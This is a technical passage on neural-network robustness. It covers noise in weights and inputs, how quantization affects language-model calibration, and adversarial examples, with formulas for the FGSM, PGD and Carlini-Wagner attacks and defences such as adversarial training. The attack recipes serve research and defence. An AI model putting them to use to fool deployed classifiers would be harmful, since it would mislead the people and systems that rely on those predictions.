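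The noise can have a fixed size or be proportional to the weights. A fixed size makes comparisons between networks difficult. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes on a neuron's weighted sum if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. In such a network, multiplying a layer's weights and constants by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 doesn't change any prediction. Noise of fixed size is then ten times weaker relative to the first layer's weights and ten times stronger relative to the next layer's.

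Proportional noise avoids this problem, but its effect depends on what it is proportional to. Noise scaled to each weight's own size hardly changes small weights, while noise scaled to the largest weight in a group can easily flip their sign. The second kind is closer to what happens on analog chips.

### From the weights to the margin

Suppose a neuron has weights w and receives the input x. Adding independent noise νᵢ with standard deviation τ to each weight changes the weighted sum from w·x to w·x + ν·x. The added term ν·x has standard deviation τ‖x‖₂, by the same calculation as for pixel noise but with weights and inputs exchanged. All neurons in the layer receive the same x but have their own weights, so their sums change independently by the same typical amount.

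In the 10,000-pixel example, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the image has an ℓ2 length of about 50. Noise with τ = 0.001, a tenth of each weight's magnitude, typically changes the margin of 2 by 0.05 and the confidence of 0.88 by less than 0.01. For 1% of draws to change the prediction, τ would have to be 0.017, larger than the magnitude of the weights.

A worst-case change of 0.001 per weight has a much larger effect. Since all pixel values are positive, lowering every weight by 0.001 reduces the margin the most. The pixel values add up to 5,000, so the margin falls by 5, from 2 to −3, and the network now predicts B with a confidence of 0.95.

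The same change would occur without an attacker if all the devices on an analog chip drifted by the same amount. Jacobson and colleagues assume noise with an average of zero, reasoning that a constant shift of the weights can compensate for any other average. A proportional loss is less harmful in this example. If every weight shrank by a tenth, the margin would only fall to 1.8.

In a deep network, a small weight change ν alters the margin by approximately g·ν, where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. Independent noise of size τ per weight moves the margin by about τ‖g‖₂, while the worst change of that size moves it by τ(|g₁| + |g₂| + …). For P weights, the worst change can move the margin up to √P times as far as independent noise does. This ratio is 100 in the example and up to about 3,300 in a network with 11 million weights, as long as the change is small enough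 for the approximation to hold.

Unlike pixel noise, one draw of weight noise shifts the margins of all nearly grey images by almost the same amount and towards the same class. In the example, the plain grey background has a length of 50, and the image's deviations from it have a length of only 2. The background, which these images share, therefore accounts for practically all of the typical change of 0.05, and the deviations contribute about 0.002.

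### Through the later layers

A disturbance δ in one layer's output changes the next layer's sums by Wδ, where W is the next layer's weight matrix. If the next layer's weights are noisy too, they add another disturbance. ReLU cannot enlarge the difference between a clean sum and a disturbed one, and it removes the difference if both are negative. Whether a disturbance grows therefore depends mainly on the weight matrices. The norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector.

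Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, use these norms to bound the effect of a disturbance. For an input disturbance, the bound is the product of the norms of all layers. If rounding adds an error of size e at the input of each of three layers, the total error at the output is at most

e · (‖W₃‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂‖‖W₁‖)

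The bound is 14e when the norms are 2, mostly because of the error that passes through all three layers, and 0.875e when the norms are 0.5. It is often far too pessimistic for random noise, because a disturbance reaches the bound only if it points in the direction that each layer amplifies most.

Maheshwari and colleagues, who worked at the chip maker AMD and the University of Texas, therefore also measured the sensitivity of whole networks. Their estimator resembles a condition number, which in numerical analysis measures how strongly a calculation amplifies errors in its input:

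κ = (‖δy‖ / ‖y‖) / (‖δx‖ / ‖x‖)

Here x is the input, y is the list of logits, and δx and δy are the changes in each. If κ is 100, a relative change of 0.1% in the input changes the output by 10%.

On 16,500 ImageNet photographs, small image changes designed to cause errors gave an average κ of 102 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19, with maxima of 651 and 825. Random changes of the same size gave an average below 2 for AlexNet and about 3 for VGG-19.

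They convert κ into a number of bits by rounding log₂κ up and adding 1. The largest values of κ give 11 bits for the input, while a κ of 3 gives 3 bits. Using 11 bits is a cautious choice where errors could combine in the worst possible way, but it is far more than random rounding errors require. Even 11 bits may not always be enough, because the figure comes from the largest κ found in a sample.

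The experiments disturbed only the inputs, and Maheshwari and colleagues leave noise in the weights to future work. In the linear example, κ is the same whether the change acts on the pixels or on the weights. It is ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂ / m = 25 for a worst-case change and 0.25 for random noise. In a deep network, κ can differ between inputs and weights because weight noise enters at every layer.

Li and Saad (2019), in *Large Deviation Analysis of Function Sensitivity in Random Deep Neural Networks*, calculate how weight noise affects the outputs of very wide networks with random weights. They replace each weight by √(1 − η²) times its old value plus η times a new random weight, which keeps the typical size of the weights constant. The effect depends heavily on the type of neuron. They calculate that with η = 0.1 and neurons that output only a sign, the noise changes 3% of outputs after one layer, 12%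 after two, 23% after three, 32% after four and 38% after five. If the first four layers use ReLU and only the last one outputs signs, 7% of the final outputs change.

The same analysis covers two common ways of shrinking a network. Randomly deleting 1% of the connections and rescaling the rest has the same effect as η = 0.1. Binarization, which keeps only the sign of each weight, corresponds to η of about 0.6. These networks are untrained, however, and Li and Saad connect the robustness of the ReLU version to the simplicity of the functions it computes. A network whose output hardly depends on its input is robust to many disturbances, but it can't reliably tell classes apart.

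### Easy and hard tasks

In trained networks, noise tolerance also depends on the task. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to distinguish two classes of images (*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, 2025). They used visual similarity to choose an easy and a hard pair of classes. For handwritten digits, the easy pair was 0 and 7, and the hard pair was 7 and 9. They then added noise drawn uniformly between −a and a to each weight, and averaged the results over 100 trained networks per task.

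The networks trained on easy pairs kept their accuracy at higher noise levels, both for digits and for pictures of clothing. The noise had the same absolute size for all networks, so differences in weight size could have distorted the comparison. For digits, the easy-task networks tolerated the noise better even though their weights were smaller, which made the noise relatively stronger. For clothing, their weights were larger, which may account for part of their advantage. Easy-task networks may also tolerate more noise because clearly different classes leave larger margins relative to it, but the experiment did not measure margins.

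Binarization separated the tasks even more clearly. It barely changed the accuracy of networks that distinguish 0 from 3, but reduced the accuracy of those that distinguish 1 from 7 to about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on clean data did not predict this difference, since the networks had classified every pair of digits with more than 98% accuracy before binarization.

Adding moderate noise to the weights before binarization raised the accuracy of the binarized networks. Binarization gives a tiny weight as much influence as a large one, and moderate noise mainly changes the signs of tiny weights. Jankowski and colleagues obtained a similar improvement by flipping the signs of the smallest weights directly. The noise only recovered some of the accuracy lost to binarization, so the result does not mean that noise improves an ordinary network.

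They also binarized one layer at a time in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to find names in text. Binarizing an early layer sharply reduced the model's performance, while binarizing a later one had little effect, possibly because a disturbance in an early layer passes through all the layers after it.

### Training networks to tolerate noise

Jacobson and colleagues tried to make networks more tolerant by disturbing the weights during training. They used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter. One method adds random noise at each training step. The other, sharpness-aware minimization, first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. It approximates training against the worst-case weight change of a given ℓ2 size. Both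 methods favour flat minima, which are parameter settings near which the loss rises slowly.

| Training method | No noise | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| Random weight noise of 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| Approximate worst-case change (size 0.3) | 80.3% | 79.1% | 76.8% | 66.5% | 52.9% |

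The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100. Training with strong random noise lowered the undisturbed network's accuracy by about two percentage points but raised accuracy at the highest noise level by about 14. The worst-case method was more accurate under weak noise and also improved the undisturbed network's accuracy, but it was less accurate under strong noise. When Jacobson and colleagues increased its step size further, training stalled in regions where the loss was flat but still high. Increasing the disturbance gradually during training reduced this problem. At a noise level of 0.07, the best accuracy rose from 61.4% to 65.3% for random noise and from 53.6% to 60.2% for the worst-case method.

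Engineers usually train networks with the noise level they expect on the chip. Jacobson and colleagues found that training with somewhat stronger noise gave the highest accuracy at all four test noise levels, and they derive a bound on the expected loss that allows for this result. Accuracy was only 0.01 to 2 percentage points higher than with matched noise, a gain of at most about one standard deviation across noise draws, so the evidence for using much stronger noise is modest.

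Longer training can also reduce noise tolerance. In an ordinary training run, accuracy with noisy weights peaked early and then declined. Monitoring only accuracy on clean test images would not reveal this decline, because that accuracy kept rising.

In simulations of two kinds of analog memory, the benefit of training with noise depended on the size of the hardware's errors. With resistive memory, accuracy was 65.6% after ordinary training and 74.3% after training with gradually increasing random noise. A type of flash memory had errors about a tenth as large, and the network trained without noise lost no accuracy on it. These results cover only accuracy, and a network can keep its accuracy under noise while its confidence changes.

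### Bit faults in large models

Random bit faults differ from the noise considered so far because they change very few values, sometimes by enormous amounts. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated temporary faults in a graphics processor running six language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They ran each model 4,000 times with one to eight random faults. The share of abnormal runs was 21.7% with one fault and 85.6% with eight.

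These two figures are consistent with faults acting independently. If each fault has a 21.7% chance of causing an abnormal run, eight faults cause one with probability 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%. Most single faults have no visible effect, but the model doesn't become more resistant as faults accumulate.

Chai and colleagues count a run as abnormal if the program crashes or even one output token changes, so an abnormal run can still contain the right answer. The faults they study occur during the computation and disappear afterwards, whereas a fault in a stored weight could affect every later answer unless error correction repairs it.

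*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) compared faults in weights with faults in computed values, using three open models and 13 tasks. It found that layers which increase the number of values tend to damp errors, while layers which reduce the number tend to amplify them. Errors did more harm while the model was reading the prompt and producing the first token than later, because each new token builds on the earlier ones.

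Early layers partly corrected errors, which seems to contradict the DistilBERT result. But a network may be able to correct a fault that starts in a single place, as in these experiments, and still be unable to correct for binarization, which changes every weight in a layer.

### What quantization does to a language model's confidence

Quantization is the form of parameter noise that users of language models are most likely to encounter. Evaluations of it often report only the loss of accuracy, but Khan and colleagues at Intel also measured confidence. They rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B and asked each model 1,200 four-option multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the largest probability among the four answer letters.

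| Model and weights | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 16 bits | 49.4% | 0.676 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| 0.6B, 6 bits | 51.2% | 0.679 | 0.167 | 0.686 |
| 0.6B, 4 bits | 35.1% | 0.683 | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| 0.6B, 3 bits | 25.4% | 0.767 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| 0.6B, random noise | 38.6% | 0.609 | 0.224 | 0.612 |
| 1.7B, 16 bits | 67.4% | 0.914 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| 1.7B, 6 bits | 68.3% | 0.926 | 0.242 | 0.782 |
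| 1.7B, 4 bits | 61.8% | 0.902 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| 1.7B, 3 bits | 26.6% | 0.617 | 0.351 | 0.495 |
| 1.7B, random noise | 50.0% | 0.819 | 0.319 | 0.692 |

The rounding error was about 2.5% of the typical size of a weight at 6 bits, 11% at 4 bits and 26% at 3 bits. At 6 bits, neither model lost accuracy or calibration. At 4 bits, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, but its confidence stayed the same, and it became much worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. At 3 bits, its accuracy was no better than chance, and its average confidence was 0.77.

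The rows for random noise use Gaussian noise of the same strength as the 4-bit rounding error. For the larger model, this noise lowered accuracy by 17 points and rounding lowered it by only 6, so random noise is an unreliable stand-in for quantization. More careful quantization methods reduce accuracy less than round-to-nearest at 3 and 4 bits.

The smaller model's confidence stayed high at 4 bits largely because the model had become strongly biased toward "A", which it answered 78% of the time although the correct answer was equally often in each position. When Khan and colleagues averaged its probabilities over four orders of the options, which cancels such a bias, the ECE fell from 0.332 to 0.087 and accuracy rose to 47.8%.

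Even answers with a large margin before rounding became less consistent after it. At 16 bits, reordering the options never changed the smaller model's answers to the questions with the widest margins. At 4 bits, two different orders led to different answers to these questions 51% of the time. For the larger model, the figure rose from 2% to 17%.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found much smaller effects on calibration. They tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters on five data sets, using two widely available quantization methods with 8 and 4 bits. Of the 80 changes in ECE, 11 had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and six of these 11 were improvements. Forty-eight of the 80 changes were demonstrably smaller than 0.02.

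The two studies differ in their quantization methods and in how they score answers. Abbas and colleagues scored the text of each option separately, so the model could not favour an option's letter. Yet their largest loss of calibration, an increase in ECE of 0.154, also came from a preference for one answer. On a set of yes/no questions, the smallest model's share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19% after quantization, although "yes" was correct for 62% of the questions. After they removed this shift by adding a constant to the model's scores, the ECE was 0.031 lower than before quantization.

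In the linear example, weight noise shifts the predictions for all images towards the same class, because most of the disturbance comes through the part that the images share. Something similar may happen in language models, though neither study tested this explanation. It would affect the choice of correction, since temperature scaling cannot undo a shift that favours one answer, but adding a constant to that answer's logit can.

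Other studies also found that quantization can either improve or worsen calibration. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports slightly lower average confidence at 4 bits in most cases. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Proskurina and colleagues, in which 4-bit quantization raised the calibration error and mostly affected examples the original model was already uncertain about. For models that match images with text, *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that quantization often improved calibration if the training data were carefully selected, and worsened it if they were noisy web data. Quantizing the part that processes text was especially harmful, increasing the calibration error by 98%.

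*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that averages over all answers can hide a change in how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Separate averages for correct and wrong answers, or the AUROC, would reveal the change.

With some 8-bit methods, an answer can also depend on which other questions the computer processes at the same time. Abbas and colleagues tested an 8-bit method that rounds the signals inside the network as well as the weights. Rearranging the questions in a batch changed 0.8–6.4% of its answers. In some models, this changed more answers than switching from 16 to 8 bits did. With a 4-bit method that rounds only the weights, rearranging the questions changed at most 0.4% of answers.

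A user who sets a confidence threshold should do so on the quantized model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a procedure that lets a model answer only when it is confident enough to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. When the threshold was set separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits, all three models tested stayed below the 10% limit. Quantization had more effect on the share of questions they answered.

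## Adversarial perturbations

As with the weights, a worst-case change to the input does far more damage than random noise, and an attacker can usually reach the input more easily than the weights. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that such a change can be too small to see. They searched for the smallest alteration that would make AlexNet assign a correctly classified photograph to a wrong class of their choice. On average, they had to change the pixels by only about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. AlexNet classified all the published examples of altered photographs as ostriches.

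"Intriguing properties of neural networks" introduced the term adversarial examples for inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, and reported making one from every image tried. On MNIST, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made a small network misclassify all of its training images. Gaussian noise caused no errors in the same network at σ = 0.1 and errors on 5% of the images at σ = 0.3.

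Adversarial examples made for one network can also cause errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the adversarial examples made for the first, compared with 2.4% of images with Gaussian noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the adversarial changes to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for Gaussian noise of that size. The two networks had no training images in common, so the effect cannot depend only on quirks of one training set. An attacker without access to a network can therefore train a substitute and use adversarial examples made for it against the original.

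### The worst small change to a linear classifier

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. For a linear classifier, a change δ moves the margin by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …

The attacker can choose each term separately. The lowest possible value of wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker gets by lowering the pixel by ε if its weight is positive and raising it by ε if its weight is negative. The largest possible fall in the margin is therefore

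ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

In the 10,000-pixel example, ‖w‖₁ = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. An attack with ε = 0.05 therefore lowers the margin by 5, from 2 to −3, and the network predicts B with a confidence of 0.95. The pixels at 0.52 drop to 0.47 and those at 0.48 rise to 0.53, so the image is still a nearly even grey. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 typically moves the margin by only 0.05. The attack begins to succeed just above ε = 0.02, the value at which every pixel becomes the same grey.

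If the limit is on the ℓ2 size of the change instead, the best attack changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, and a change of size r lowers the margin by r‖w‖₂. All weights in the example have the same magnitude, so both attacks change every pixel by the same amount. With unequal weights, the ℓ2 attack changes the most influential pixels most, while the ℓ∞ attack still changes every pixel by the full ε.

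*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that small changes to individual pixels can have a larger combined effect when there are more pixels. With n pixels and an average absolute weight a, changing each pixel by at most ε can reduce the margin by as much as εna. This reduction grows in proportion to n only if the weights don't shrink as pixels are added. If training kept ‖w‖₂ constant, the largest possible reduction would grow no faster than √n.

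### Computing attacks on deep networks

A deep network is not linear, but its gradient describes how the loss responds to very small changes in each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as if this response stayed the same over the whole permitted range:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the training loss for the correct class y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The method raises each pixel by ε if that increases the loss and lowers it by ε otherwise. It is exact for a two-class linear classifier and needs only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

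One large step can miss the worst change if the loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

The attack starts at a random point within the limit and moves each pixel by α. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for individual images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images with very similar losses. They therefore conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though their experiments can't rule out rare perturbations with much higher loss that PGD never found.

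FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the highest loss. The third approach fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that produces it, as Szegedy and colleagues did in their original search. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made this search much more effective. To turn an image x into class t, their ℓ2 attack minimizes

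‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

The first term keeps the change small. With κ = 0, the second term measures how far the score of class t is below that of the leading class, and it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. With a larger κ, the search continues until t leads by κ, so the attacker can also choose how confident the wrong prediction will be. The predicted class doesn't change if c is too small, and the perturbation is larger than necessary if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeat the search with different values of c to find the smallest one that works.

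On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their attack always changed the predicted class, using perturbations with an average ℓ2 size of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, the best earlier method. Colour values in an 8-bit image can only change in steps of 1/255, so a perturbation of size 0.32 can alter at most about 2.5% of the 268,203 colour values in each photograph.

The size of the smallest adversarial perturbation that a search finds is an upper bound on the distance from the input to the decision boundary, because a smaller perturbation might also change the prediction. Ruling this out requires a mathematical proof.

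### Near-linearity

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small, low-probability regions that random sampling almost never hits but that exist near almost every image. Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against this. When they moved an image along the direction given by FGSM, the logits changed almost linearly with the step size ε, and the wrong prediction persisted over a wide range of ε. They argue that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Engineers prefer activation functions such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

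This explanation also accounts for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both made an error, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when they compared the deep network with a network whose units respond only to inputs near particular stored points. An ensemble that averaged 12 networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed to mislead it.

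*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the paper computes where a straight path between two inputs passes from one piece to the next. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

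The result refutes a strict version of the linear explanation, in which the network is exactly linear between an image and its adversarial example. But a function can bend many times and still stay close to a straight line. Carlini and Wagner examined paths from 1,000 test images to their adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the logit of the target class had a correlation above 0.9 with a straight line. Near-linearity therefore still explains well how small changes can add up, but not why training gives so much weight to patterns that people can't see.

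### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks rely on these patterns because the patterns help predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image.

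Suppose that in the 10,000-pixel example, every image of class A has the same faint pattern and every image of class B has its inverse, so that the weighted sum w·x is 2 for A and −2 for B. Scaled to variance 1, this sum is a feature f(x) that predicts the class perfectly, with an average y·f(x) of 1. An attacker with ε = 0.05 lowers this average to (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5. Ordinary training does not penalize the use of such a feature, since it predicts the class of every unaltered image correctly.

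Ilyas and colleagues tested their claim by building new training sets. For one, they started with a network already trained to resist attacks. For each CIFAR-10 image, they altered a second, randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same activations as the first in the network's last hidden layer, then gave it the first image's label. The second image's other features were unrelated to this label, so learning them would do little to help a new network predict it. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images had good accuracy both on clean test images and under attack. When they started with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness.

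In the other experiment, they perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. An image might be labelled "cat" although a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained information useful for recognising the classes.

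This is strong evidence that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations containing no features that a new network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are outside the original setting. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good image representations from them alone.

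### Is some vulnerability unavoidable?

A third explanation is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Consider a classifier that calls a 10,000-pixel image "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. If every pixel is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, two such images are typically about 41 apart in ℓ2 distance. But an image is typically only about 0.29 from the boundary between bright and dark, because the average over so many pixels is always close to 0.5. Changing every pixel by about 0.003 is enough to change the class.

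Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, and it doesn't depend on the choice of classifier. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarizes earlier theorems showing that if points are spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube, any division of the space into a few classes of appreciable size leaves most points close to a point of another class. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extended the argument to other distributions. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the probability that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example nearby approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, provided that the probability density of each class stays bounded.

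Real photographs may not satisfy this condition, because they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The degree of concentration limits how robust any model can be, as *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) explains. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration for real data sets and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. More robust classifiers should therefore be possible, although training them may require many more examples than ordinary training, according to a result by Schmidt and colleagues that the 2025 paper cites.

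### Adversarial training

If networks use fragile features because the training loss rewards them, one remedy is to change the loss. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss that an attacker can cause near each training image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where |δᵢ| ≤ ε

E stands for the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the engineer's.

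Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with PGD. For each batch of training images, the attack finds perturbed versions with a high loss under the current weights. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these versions, keeping the correct labels. It computes new perturbations for the next batch because the old ones may not work against the updated weights. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps, so each weight update required seven extra gradient computations.

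Danskin's theorem justifies the procedure because it shows that, under suitable conditions, the gradient at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. ReLU networks don't meet these conditions exactly, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in practice the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact solution, which replaces each example's margin m with m − ε‖w‖₁. In the 10,000-pixel example with ε = 0.05, this raises the loss from 0.13 to 3.05. Making all the weights larger raises the loss further, because the worst-case margin is already negative and becomes more negative by the same factor. The classifier has to rely on stronger patterns instead. If the two classes differ only in the faint pattern, no classifier can be robust at this value of ε, since an attacker can turn images of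 both classes into the same plain grey.

Training with FGSM examples protects a network against them far better than training with random noise. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it lowered the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at every pixel during training, the network still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM examples.

Robust classification also seems to require larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn the task from clean images. On CIFAR-10, a large network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly when PGD could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

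### How weak attacks exaggerate robustness

When an attack fails, either the network has no adversarial example within the limit or the attack didn't find one. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Its accuracy was 86.0% when they instead used perturbations computed for an ordinary network. An evaluator who used only these transferred perturbations would conclude that the network was almost fully robust.

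Networks can also learn to resist one attack without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε, training on FGSM examples made networks overfit to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, leaving them with no robustness to PGD. Later one-step training methods work better but can still fail at large perturbation limits. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one such method reached 22.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, close to the 23.8% for PGD training. At 32/255, the one-step method had zero robust accuracy, compared with 4.1% for PGD training.

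Some reported accuracies under attack are impossible. Mądry and colleagues cite a study that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same grey, so true accuracy at ε = 0.5 or above can't be better than guessing.

A defence can make an attack fail without moving the decision boundary. In defensive distillation, engineers train a network with its logits divided by a temperature, often 100, and record the probabilities it gives for the training images. They then train a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and use it without the division. The method reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

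Carlini and Wagner traced most of this apparent robustness to a numerical effect. The second network learns logits about 100 times as large to compensate for the division during training. Without the division, its softmax outputs are so close to 0 and 1 that a computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero, which leaves an attack that follows this gradient with no direction in which to change the input.

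The linear example shows why this offers no real protection. Multiplying all the weights by 100 raises the margin from 2 to 200 and makes the loss gradient far too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. But an attacker can still change the prediction by changing each pixel by only slightly more than 0.02.

Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits directly, so it avoids the rounding problem. It succeeded on every image they tried, and on MNIST the defence raised the average ℓ2 size of the change it needed only from 1.76 to 2.2. Dividing the logits by T before computing the gradient should have made FGSM work again too, but the defence still worked against it, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

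Evaluators now usually run several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, tests its defence with FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. *Auto-ART* (2026) adds a preliminary check that compares attacks that have access to the network's gradients with attacks that don't. If the attacks without access do better, the gradients are probably misleading.

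### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for image classifiers, tests all entries with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained models with that of ordinary networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. It therefore misclassifies about 6% of test images without an attack and another 18% only under attack. The listed models date from no later than 2024, so newer ones may do better. Published comparisons don't always use the highest entry. *Auto-ART*, for example, describes a model with 70.69% robust accuracy as the state of the art.

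| Data set and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy relative to similar ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The two CIFAR-10 rows cover attacks of very different strength. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the limit in the second row. The ImageNet row uses a smaller ℓ∞ limit, but the networks must distinguish 1,000 classes instead of ten.

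The last column is approximate because Bunzel found published accuracies for identical designs for only about half of the models and used related designs for the rest. Among the exact matches, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls by an average of 14.0 points. The loss is smaller for the strongest entries on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust models at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

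Robust accuracy at 8/255 is also a poor guide to robust accuracy under larger perturbations. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, an 18-layer network with PGD training had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. Random guessing would score 10%.

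## How the three sensitivities are related

Noise in the data, noise in the parameters and adversarial perturbations all affect a prediction by changing its margin. The same approximation applies to all three, and it indicates when robustness to one should also lead to robustness to another.

### One formula for inputs and parameters

If the input changes by δ and the parameters change by ν, and both changes are small, then

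change in margin ≈ gₓ·δ + g_θ·ν

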